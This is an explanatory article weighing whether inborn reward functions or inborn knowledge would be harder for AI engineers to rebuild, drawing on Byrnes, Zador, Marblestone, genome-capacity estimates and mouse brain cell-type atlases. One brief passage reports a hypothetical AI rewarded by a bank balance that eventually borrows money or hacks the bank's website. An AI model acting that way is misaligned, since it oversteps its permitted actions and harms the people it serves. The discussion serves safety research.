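# Whether innate reward functions or innate knowledge would be harder for AI engineers to rebuild

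## What evolution gives a brain, and what rebuilding it would involve

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical AI with general human-level ability that learns by the same main principles as the human brain. Researchers who think someone will build it mostly expect neuroscientists and programmers to work out how the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns, and then write the same procedure in software. If this succeeds, the engineer will have a program that can learn but has not yet learned anything, and must decide what else to give it so that it can become competent.

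A learning procedure doesn't produce useful behavior on its own. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess, Go and a range of video games by trial and error. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that if a programmer fixed MuZero's reward at zero, the program would emit random outputs forever.

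A newborn animal has inborn signals that make food good and injury bad, some abilities that work without practice, and a timetable for maturing. Natural selection produced these over hundreds of millions of years, and an engineer has to find a substitute for each. Researchers disagree about whether the inborn rewards or the inborn knowledge would be harder to rebuild.

### The basic terms

A young squirrel that has just left the nest has to learn to find acorns. When it acts, a signal in its brain scores the result. In reinforcement learning, the learner uses such scores to learn, becoming more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The score is the reward, and the rule that computes it from what happened is the reward function. The squirrel's reward function might include the components "eating when hungry is good" and "pain is bad". An inborn component of this kind is called an innate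 drive, or primary reward.

Most of what the squirrel does earns nothing at the time. Climbing down a trunk feeds nobody, though it may lead to food. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation:

V(now) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Say that biting into an acorn gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. With the acorn in its paws and the bite one step away, the squirrel is in a situation worth 1. The foot of the oak, a step earlier, is worth 0.9, and the branch before that 0.81. The squirrel does not know these numbers at first. It can learn them from its own surprises, by computing at each step

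error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and moving V(now) a little in the direction of the error. If it thought the branch worthless and then lands at the foot of the oak, already knowing that spot to be worth 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, and the branch goes up in its estimation. Some dopamine neurons in real brains respond much as this error term would. How far the brain as a whole does reinforcement learning is still in dispute, partly because people define the term more or less broadly.

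A brain inherits its reward function and learns its value function from experience. For example, a squirrel inherits whatever makes acorns pleasant when it is hungry, and it learns to like a particular oak.

The squirrel also learns things that no reward covers, such as what a branch will look like after a leap. Machine-learning engineers train a network to make such predictions with a loss function, also called a cost function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For example, it might compute the squared difference between the predicted view and the actual one. Training changes the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, to reduce the loss. This kind of loss carries more information than a reward because it shows the direction in which each output was wrong, while a reward only scores the result overall.

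Engineers building a robot squirrel could spare it much of this learning by first training its network to predict the next frame in thousands of hours of woodland film. It could then tell an acorn from a pebble before it received any reward. This is called pretraining, and developers do the same with large language models, using text instead of film. A real squirrel gets no such training, though some researchers count evolution as a kind of pretraining. Byrnes rejects that comparison in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026).

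### What the animal inherits

A genome supplies four things that matter here: a learning algorithm with its architecture, steering signals, innate knowledge, and a developmental schedule.

The engineer in the opening example already has the learning algorithm. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs start out useless to the organism and become useful only through learning. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. They still have innate features, including rules for changing connections, rules for producing outputs from what they have learned, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as learning rates, which can differ from place to place and change with age. By his definition, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches would still learn from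 scratch, though he doubts that the real cortex is anything like that.

Steering signals are the inborn rewards, error signals and attention cues that train these learning parts. In Byrnes's scheme, they come from the Steering Subsystem, which also runs reflexes. It makes up the remaining tenth or less of the brain and is mostly hypothalamus and brainstem. The human cortex and the squirrel cortex work in roughly similar ways, and Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, attributes most of the difference in what they learn to steering. In his deliberately oversimplified version, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

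Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, but it has given animals a long list of drives. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who once worked at DeepMind and now heads the research organisation Convergent Research, explains why in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. A reward for survival or reproduction itself would come too late to teach an animal anything, since it could not use a lesson learned from its own death. Food, warmth, play and exploration bring rewards early enough to shape behaviour.

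Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions, which vary between brain areas and over development. Byrnes describes one reward function made up of many drives, and treats the other error signals as separate supervision for particular regions. Much of the difference is in vocabulary, because both expect a large collection of inborn signals, but it also affects what an engineer would have to build. An engineer writing a single reward function has to decide how much pain a meal is worth, since every drive contributes to the same total. Using separate losses leaves fewer trade-offs to set, but the engineer must decide which signal trains which part of the network.

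Innate knowledge is information that an animal has, before any experience, about the world or how to act in it. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives several examples: a colt walks within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and mice take cover from a dark shape looming overhead. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador considers such innate knowledge the main reason animals function so soon after birth.

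However, some inborn behaviours can develop without inborn know-how. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. Every bird of the species would learn to sing properly by trial and error, guided by that recognition. An observer would call the song innate even though the genome had supplied only a reward. Knowledge and reward can therefore partly replace each other in nature, and presumably in engineering too, so a list of what animals can do does not by itself show which of the two they inherited.

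The developmental schedule is the timetable that changes steering signals, learning rates and available senses as the animal grows. A duckling forms a template of its parent soon after hatching, then uses it to set goals for later learning, such as how to forage. The order matters because a reward for staying near the parent is useless until the duckling can identify the parent. Marblestone and colleagues hypothesize a similar sequence for face recognition, in which an area first trains on a crude cue, two dots above a line, and only later on expressions, with error signals from regions concerned with social reward. Changes in the drives themselves are easier to identify. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists puberty among the triggers that alter the relative strength of an animal's drives. A machine might need a timetable for the same reasons. Byrnes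 thinks that a brain-like AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training but could probably do without one later, once it had learned that seeking out information is useful.

### The genome's information budget

All four parts of the inheritance have to fit into the genome, and its capacity is easy to work out. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the total is

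3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

This is a ceiling. Much of the genome serves to keep cells alive at all, work that human cells share with yeast.

Listing the brain's connections would take far more information than the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a full list for the human cortex, with its 10¹⁰ or so neurons, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 170,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calculates a figure for the whole brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, identifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. At a thousand connections per neuron, listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, not including the strength of each connection.

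The genome of an animal with a small nervous system can have enough room to specify every connection between neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries and takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

Given these figures, the genome can hold rules for wiring the human brain, but not a list of every connection. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and a rule that matches chemical markers on cell surfaces can produce more interesting circuits. The cortex also seems to repeat similar modules many times, and specifying a second copy requires almost no extra information.

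Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether rules this compact can carry knowledge or only a layout. They paired a network of about 600,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits with a "genomic" network of about 2,000. The genomic network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the whole large network pair by pair. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the genomic network to the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the genomic one, and repeated the cycle. The final rebuilt network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a random network and about 98% for a fully trained one. With an even smaller genomic network, at 1,038-fold compression, the rebuilt network got 79% right without training.

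So a good deal of knowledge can survive heavy compression, at least for a narrow task. But recognizing digits is much simpler than what a squirrel has to do, and a factor of a thousand is well short of a factor of 170,000. When the team retrained the digit network on pictures of clothing, it learned a little more slowly than a network that started from random weights. On more complex problems, the compressed networks did transfer better to new tasks.

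The human genome's 750 megabytes have room for a fair amount of innate knowledge in compressed form, and ample room for a reward function, which by one estimate would fill only about a thousand lines of code. Biology also allows larger genomes. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours. Finding out how much of the human inheritance is knowledge and how much is reward requires evidence from anatomy and genetics, because it can't be calculated from the size of the genome.

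### What "harder" can mean

People who argue about which part is harder to rebuild often have different kinds of difficulty in mind.

One measure of difficulty is how much information someone has to write down. Rewards can require very little. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) invites the reader to imagine swapping the two signs. The same program would then train itself to become superb at losing.

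A short answer can still take many trials to find. A ten-digit telephone number holds only about 33 bits, but guessing it might take ten billion calls. Reward functions seem hard to find by trial and error, because a reward function has to be judged by how the learner turns out, and each test may take a whole training run. An engineer can test innate knowledge sooner, for example by checking whether a robot spider can catch a fly before any training. Evolution could rely on slow tests because it ran them on quadrillions of animals.

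Engineers can copy from an enormous record of what people know, in books, film and software, but they have no comparable record of the signals that pass from the hypothalamus to the cortex of a growing child. Neuroscientists can recover some of this information by studying brains directly, though according to Byrnes, nobody yet knows how the brain implements the drives behind sympathy or generosity.

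Finally, errors in a reward function can be harder to notice than errors in knowledge. A robot with wrong beliefs about branches falls out of the tree, but it could climb well for years with the wrong reward. Byrnes gives the example of an AI whose reward is the balance of a bank account. He expects this to work for a while, then fail catastrophically once the AI is capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

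These difficulties need not occur together. A reward function could be short but still be hard to find, impossible to copy and hard to check reliably, while engineers could acquire terabytes of knowledge with little more than a download.

### The two main positions

Some think the rewards and their developmental timetable are the hard part. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone says his hunch is that AI researchers have neglected the specific loss functions that train a brain. He suggests that evolution produced many such functions, each switched on at its own stage of development, and rather little in the way of pretrained weights. His *Asterisk* essay adds that researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, which leaves training signals as the least explored ingredient.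 The case for this view is stronger if human data can replace whatever knowledge animals inherit, because pretraining would then supply that knowledge while the drives would still have no equivalent source.

Others think that rewards are fairly easy to specify. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, argue a version of this in their essay *The Era of Experience*, which Byrnes quotes and disputes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). They would build rewards from what a machine can measure and use a modest amount of user feedback to adjust the mixture. If a user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be the user's exam results. This example suits a system that already knows what Spanish and exams are, but is less help with a learner that starts out knowing nothing. Zador also shifts attention away from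 rewards, but for a different reason. He locates nature's "secret sauce" in innate wiring.

Byrnes agrees with each side about different drives. He does not think the drives a system needs to become generally intelligent would be too hard to write. He suggests curiosity and perhaps an attraction to human speech, which would need only a rough speech detector. He thinks a good researcher might get these drives right after a couple of tries, though he allows that it could also prove very hard. But he argues that a machine can be generally intelligent without social drives, as high-functioning sociopaths are, so he expects developers to leave them out until they already have a working AGI.

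## How much of the brain's inheritance is knowledge and how much is reward

An engineer who wants to replace what evolution gives a brain first needs to know what that is. Nobody has directly measured how much of it is knowledge and how much is reward. Researchers argue from the behaviour of newborn animals, the wiring of different brain regions and, since 2023, counts of the cell types in an entire mouse brain.

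### Byrnes's division of the brain

Byrnes's claim that over 90% of the human brain learns from scratch depends on which regions he counts. He uses "cortex" broadly to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Together with the striatum, a group of structures beneath it, this cortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum adds about another 10%. In 2024 he lowered the figure from 96% after excluding the thalamus and the pallidum, a neighbour of the striatum, and he still expects to find small exceptions.

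He compares the brain's learning parts to the ability to recall events, which is valuable but doesn't help a newborn that has no events to recall. In his view, the whole cortex, striatum and cerebellum are sophisticated memory systems of various kinds, and they all start out empty in this sense.

The hypothalamus and brainstem also change with experience, but in a more limited way. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. Another in rats raises the everyday appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Byrnes compares these changes to counters in a computer program, where a fixed rule adjusts one or a few quantities, while a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

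The 90% figure describes volume, which is a poor guide to how much is inherited, because a large storage area can start out blank. If Byrnes is right, the large part of the brain mostly stores what the animal has learned, and the small part holds most of the inherited details about food, predators and mates.

### The evidence for learning from scratch

Byrnes gives four kinds of evidence, and he is most persuaded by how much the hypothesis has helped him explain. For years he has assumed that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, and has tried to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology on that assumption. He reasons that if it were wrong he would soon have reached a dead end, but he says he keeps finding satisfying explanations. Other people have less reason to be persuaded, since he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

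Newborns offer a more direct test of whether the cortex starts out useless, because if it does, some other part of the brain must produce every useful thing a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think much of the literature on early childhood wrongly credits the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

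Experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, however. Two well-known books on child development report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Researchers have disputed this for decades, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real ability might be learned. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn from, and a fetus can learn from sounds and its own movements.

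The third line of evidence is that circuits are broadly similar across the adult cortex, even though its regions handle tasks as different as vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. A single learning algorithm could do all these jobs if each region received different inputs and training signals, much as engineers train one type of neural network to produce text, images or robot movements. Byrnes adds that the older three-layered cortex shades gradually into the six-layered kind. He would expect this if the two differed only in their settings, because the intermediate forms would also work.

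Zador, who gives innate knowledge a much larger role, accepts part of this. He notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. But similar circuits could still have different contents at birth, just as two networks with the same architecture can have different weights. To rule that out, Byrnes needs to explain why evolution could not have set the starting weights.

Byrnes finds one in the granule cells, which are very small neurons. They seem to carry out a step called pattern separation. He explains it with a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at possible new sites from figures such as local unemployment and grocery prices. Before training a network on these figures, a programmer could mix them in thousands of random combinations and use the mixtures as the inputs. Most mixtures would be useless, but a few would capture something useful, and the network could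 learn to rely on those. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. The hippocampus and many areas of the cortex also have granule cells.

Byrnes thinks that each granule cell connects at random to some of the inputs near it. In fruit flies, the equivalent cells have different connections even in genetically identical animals. The human genome is also too small to specify the connections. Even one yes-or-no choice for each granule cell in the cerebellum would take 50 billion bits, about eight times what the genome can hold. If the connections are random, a given granule cell carries a different signal in every individual, so evolution could not have chosen useful weights for the neurons that receive its output, and those neurons have to learn them.

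This argument works best for the cerebellum. Byrnes says he is unsure about the experimental evidence in vertebrates, and a commenter on his post disputes that the cortex is wired this way. The commenter says the connections leaving the cortex's main input layer are not random, because they end on particular parts of the receiving cells. Neighbouring cells in the sensory areas also respond to similar things, so even a cell that connected to its neighbours at random would receive much the same information whichever ones it connected to, and evolution could have made use of that.

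### The case for innate knowledge

Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, and that clever learning explains much less of it than AI researchers tend to assume. He notes that many animals function well within a million seconds of birth (about twelve days), and some within 100,000 seconds (a little over one day). He doubts that even a very good learning algorithm could learn to see, move and stay alive from so little data.

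He also compares two hypothetical species that are otherwise equal. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Natural selection would favour the first, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual would still have to learn where the local groves are.

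The commenter similarly asked Byrnes why evolution wouldn't build an edge detector into the visual cortex so that animals didn't have to learn one, since edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes. Byrnes replied that random wiring would make this impossible, so his answer depends on the evidence for random wiring in the cortex.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker go further than Zador. They hold that the mind has innate modules, mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular tasks. Byrnes expects them to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Face recognition is one of the better candidates for such a module. Zador notes that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. Humans and other primates also have a patch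 of cortex that specialises in faces, and people who lose it have lasting trouble recognising them. Zador suggests that the language areas of the cortex may likewise have an innate framework that helps children learn the words and grammar of a particular language.

Most of Zador's examples are compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis, because Zador is discussing the brain as a whole. Both cite the mouse that takes cover from a dark shape overhead. Byrnes attributes this behaviour to the brainstem, which has its own visual and motor circuits. He could explain the colt's first steps and the monkeys' preference for faces in the same way. The specialised patch of cortex may also fit his hypothesis, since a region could become specialised by learning from inputs that reach it in every member of the species.

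Byrnes and Zador are also thinking of different animals. Byrnes compares species by how much of the brain is telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Zador calls humans an outlier in how much time they spend learning, and says most insect behaviour is innate. So most animal behaviour could be innate even if most of the human brain learns from scratch.

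Evidence from inside the cortex is a harder test for Byrnes. Rats have place cells in the hippocampus, each active when the rat is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time pups explore open ground outside the nest. Zador concludes that rats are born with the tendency to make maps but learn the maps themselves. Byrnes can accept this because he counts the architecture and the learning rule as inherited, and the tendency to make maps is of no use until the rat has learned a map.

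The visual cortex is harder to explain. The commenter pointed to animals that had never seen anything because experimenters had sewn their eyelids shut. Neurons in their visual cortex still responded to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would be true without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice with less coordinated waves grow up unable to follow moving stripes.

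An animal's visual cortex may learn about edges before the animal's eyes open, using patterns that its retina produces. These patterns are training data rather than knowledge or reward in the usual sense, and they arrive at a set point in development. An engineer could imitate them by training a network on artificial images before training it on real ones.

The commenter also weakens the whole distinction with a more general point, that inherited information can enter the weights through the learning rule. In the extreme case, a rule could set every weight to its adult value in the first step. The network would have learned from scratch by Byrnes's definition, even though all its knowledge came from the genome. Byrnes doubts that real learning rules contain much such detail. He thinks they must rely on very general regularities, such as the tendency of patterns to recur, because the same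 brains that evolved on the savannah could invent quantum mechanics.

Brain tissue can organise itself without any contact with the world. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* (2022) describes recordings from organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. The neurons fired spontaneously, and the researchers inferred from the timing that a few strong connections formed a skeleton, with many weaker ones around it. Groups of neurons also fired together, in step with slower electrical rhythms in the tissue.

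The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has proposed that the brain begins with a stock of ready-made firing patterns, which he likens to a dictionary of nonsense words, and that experience gives them meanings. Byrnes does not dispute this. A pattern that doesn't yet mean anything cannot help an animal find food, so a cortex full of such patterns would still be learning from scratch. The organoid recordings are evidence that the brain starts with some structure, which Byrnes never denied, but they do not show that the structure contains any knowledge.

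### Counting the brain's cell types

Marblestone thinks the number of cell types in a brain region can show how much inherited detail it holds. In his interview with Patel, he explains that a genome can connect one particular neuron to another without learning only if the two can recognise each other. They most likely do this by carrying distinctive proteins that make them connect when they touch, which requires distinct cell types. A region that learns can reuse a few types, which he compares to programming a neural network, where eight layers take hardly more code than three. If instincts are mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, those regions should have many more cell types than the cortex.

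Three research teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain in December 2023. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured which genes were active in about 7 million individual cells. After discarding poor-quality measurements, they sorted the remaining cells, about 4 million, by similarity into 5,322 clusters, each a candidate cell type. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, separately sampled 4.4 million cell nuclei and found a similar number of clusters, 4,998, of which 97% were neuronal.

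Yao and colleagues divided their neurons into these groups, apart from a few kinds that they placed elsewhere:

| Group of neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Cortex in the broad sense, excitatory | 517 |
| Striatum and pallidum, plus inhibitory neurons of the cortex | 1,051 |
| Thalamus and habenula, excitatory | 148 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory and modulatory | 1,431 |
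| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 1,040 |

The last three groups add up to 3,875 clusters, or 73% of the total. This slightly overstates the share from the hypothalamus and brainstem, because it includes some cells from the cerebellum and the extended amygdala. Some clusters also appear in two groups, and leaving those out would lower the share to about two-thirds.

Uneven sampling doesn't explain the difference. The researchers examined far more cells from the cortex than from the other regions, and the cortex is 4 to 15 times larger than any other major structure, but it had only a middling number of clusters. Langlieb and colleagues found the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two main parts of the hindbrain. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, imaged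 about 10 million cells in brain slices. They used the clusters that Yao's team had defined, so their work confirms where the cell types are but is not a third independent count. They also found that the 50 nearest neighbours of each cell included a greater mixture of neurons in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus than elsewhere.

The evidence from humans is thinner. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (2025) sorts about 433,000 cells, including non-neuronal cells, into 452 clusters. The cluster count depends on how finely the researchers divided the cells, so it can't be compared directly with the mouse figures. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites an atlas of the adult human brain that identified an unusually varied group, the "splatter neurons". Their relative abundance was highest in the midbrain, thalamus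 and hindbrain, and lowest in the telencephalon, which roughly matches the pattern in mice.

### From cell types to information

In his *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone infers from the Langlieb atlas that much of evolution's innovation went into the parts of the brain that steer learning. To reach this conclusion, he has to infer the amount of inherited information from the number of cell types, and then infer that much of this information is used to steer learning.

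The first step is uncertain because a cell type is not a fixed quantity of information. Suppose that the genome contained a table stating, for every pair of the 5,322 types, whether the first should connect to the second. The table would have

5,322 × 5,322 ≈ 28 million entries,

which is 28 million bits, or about 3.5 megabytes. That is about half a percent of the genome's capacity, so there is plenty of room for detailed wiring rules between types. A table for the 3,875 clusters in the last three groups alone would have 15 million entries, and one for the remaining 1,447 clusters would have only 2 million. By this crude measure, the imbalance in wiring information could be even larger than the imbalance in cell types.

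However, if two cell types make nearly the same connections, the genome needs very little extra information to specify the second. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain closely resemble one another, while the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer, more distinct clusters. Langlieb and colleagues could distinguish most of their clusters from all the others by a combination of about three genes, so a modest set of genes in different combinations can mark out thousands of types. The counts may also change, since Yao's team warns that some clusters may not be true cell types and that its methods probably missed some of the large, fragile neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

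When Patel asked how much of the genome goes into each part of the brain, Marblestone said he didn't know. He suggested finding the genes that distinguish and connect the cell types of the steering regions, then comparing them with the genes that make visual cortex different from auditory cortex. This comparison would come closer to measuring information than counting cell types does.

The timing of the innovation is also unclear. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the lower regions are ancient and have changed little, because animals have always needed to eat, reproduce and keep their bodies in balance. They think the cortex and other upper regions diversified faster. If so, Marblestone may be right about the total innovation over hundreds of millions of years, but more recent evolution may have done more to change the parts that learn. An engineer starting from nothing would still have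 to replace both the old and the recent innovations.

The second step, from information to steering, is weaker. The hypothalamus and brainstem do much besides train the cortex. According to Byrnes, when an animal is underfed they produce the sensation of hunger, begin rewarding the cortex for finding food, slow growth and fertility, and reduce sensitivity to pain, among other things. Only one of these is a reward. Other circuits control vomiting or raise goosebumps in the cold. Each may need its own cell types and wiring, which would be useless in a machine without a stomach or skin.

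The atlases are therefore fairly good evidence that inherited detail is concentrated outside the cortex, as Byrnes's hypothesis predicts. They provide much less evidence about how much of that detail is reward. Nobody yet knows what fraction of those 3,875 clusters helps to train the rest of the brain, and an engineer could probably ignore many of them.

### The knowledge inside a reward

Even a complete list of what each cell type does would not divide neatly into knowledge and reward, because a brain has to detect something before it can reward or punish it. A mouse's escape circuit, for example, has to detect a dark shape expanding in the upper part of the mouse's visual field.

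The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise such shapes, but different neurons will come to represent them in different mice, so the genome can't specify which neurons to connect to the escape circuit. Byrnes concludes that the lower brain needs its own senses. He says he would include two sensory systems in an AGI for the same reason, although some writers regard the duplication as clumsy design. The lower brain has a visual centre in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, as well as a separate taste centre and apparently a separate route for smells.

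A detector for expanding dark shapes is innate knowledge, because it encodes the fact that such shapes are often birds of prey. Its output produces a reflex if it goes to the legs, and the detector becomes part of the reward function if that output also goes to the learning parts of the brain as a punishment. In a human example from Marblestone, a person flinches when something small and dark moves quickly towards their body. The flinch is a reflex, but it may also count as a small negative reward that teaches the person to avoid whatever led to it.

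Simple inborn detectors can supply training labels for a skill without giving any reward, so evolution does not have to wire in the skill itself. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for moments when one object sets another moving. The model labels the likely cause of the movement as a hand, and so learns what hands look like. With an inborn face detector to locate the eyes, it can then learn to judge where someone is looking, because people usually look towards their hands.

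Each drive therefore has two parts, a detector for some situation and a signal that the brain sends when the detector responds. The detector can be much larger than the signal, which may take only a few bits to specify, for instance whether it is good or bad and how strong it should be. For a drive such as "pain is bad", nerve endings in the skin do much of the detecting, but a drive that responds to faces needs a visual system. If a human reward function did fit into a thousand lines of code, many of those lines would probably be for detecting things like spiders, faces and food.

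Engineers can already build many of the detectors. For example, they can train a network to recognise spiders from labelled photographs. But the photographs contain no information about how heavily a reward function should penalise meeting a spider compared with missing a meal.

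## Replacing innate knowledge with training on human data

A neural network can learn from knowledge that people have already recorded, such as labelled photographs of spiders, so engineers don't need to rerun the evolution that gave mice the instinct to hide from hawks. The view that innate knowledge is easier to replace than innate reward functions depends on this.

### Pretraining as a crude evolution

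Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, compared pretraining with evolution in *AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 conversation with Patel. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. That leaves no time for trial and error, so evolution must have built the skill in. Karpathy does not know how to rerun evolution, but engineers can train a network to imitate what people have put on the internet, which also gives it a great deal of built-in knowledge. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that present technology allows.

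Before large language models, he worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent had no knowledge of web pages, so it typed and clicked at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which have already learned what a search box is for. With that knowledge, an agent can earn rewards often enough to learn from them.

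Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for acquiring knowledge rather than knowledge itself, because the genome is far too small to hold a trained network's weights. Karpathy largely agreed, but he thinks pretraining a network to predict text gives it both factual knowledge and general abilities, such as picking up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. He would like to keep those abilities, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove much of the stored knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too heavily and do worse in situations unlike anything on the internet.

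In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel argued that if pretraining merely gave a network the equivalent of what evolution gives a person, a pretrained network should learn new skills about as easily as an educated person does. Instead, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each skill, and a model may make thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. By contrast, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a leading language model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once.

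These observations are compatible, because a model stores text in two very different ways. It keeps a detailed working memory of the text in its prompt, but training stores very little of each text in the weights. Patel calculated the difference for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training stored about 0.07 bits per token in the weights, while the working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. The quick learning happens in working memory, while the skills that need all those experts have to go into the weights.

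People borrow knowledge too. In most species, whatever an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information forward. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that human culture gets around this by passing on part of what each generation has learned. He makes a rough estimate of the difference in speed. If a brain changes its connections twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about

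2 × 20 × 365 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 1.3 billion updates

in the time that evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of this learning survives in the culture, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than the genome. The estimate treats a change in a whole species' genes as worth no more than half a second of one person's learning, which may be far too little. But he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and culture would still be well ahead.

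Much of what an adult knows was therefore never in the genome. An engineer who trains a network on books is using the same recorded knowledge that schools use. A machine also has an advantage over a schoolchild, because each new network can train on everything its predecessor trained on and on the predecessor's own output.

### Squeezing weights through a small genome

Engineers could also try to give a network innate knowledge in the way that nature does, by generating its starting weights from a compact code. The digit experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues was an attempt at this. They wanted a genome G that made the following sum as small as possible:

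J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

E₀ is the large network's error before any training, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much genome size counts relative to that error. In practice, the researchers chose a genome size and then minimised the error by alternating between briefly training the large network and refitting the small "genomic" one. Every neuron had a label of ten binary digits, and a pixel's label encoded its position in the image. In each of 500 cycles, the large network trained on 10,000 of the 60,000 training images. The genomic network then learned to reproduce about a sixth of the resulting weights and generated a full set, which became the large network's next starting point.

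A genomic network with 1,973 parameters cannot store each of the large network's 636,010 parameters, so it has to find regularities among them. Each cycle also pushes the large network towards weights that have such regularities. This 322-fold compression produced the network that classified 94% of digits correctly before training.

To test whether the knowledge lay in the wiring, the team shuffled the generated weights among the connections. Accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, so it mattered which neurons the strong weights connected. But when trained, the shuffled network learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the overall distribution of the weights, which takes very little information to specify.

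The researchers think the digit network didn't help with clothing pictures because digits are so simple that it had learned features specific to them. They then used a nine-layer network with about 1.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes. At 92-fold compression, the network recognised 76% of the photographs before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

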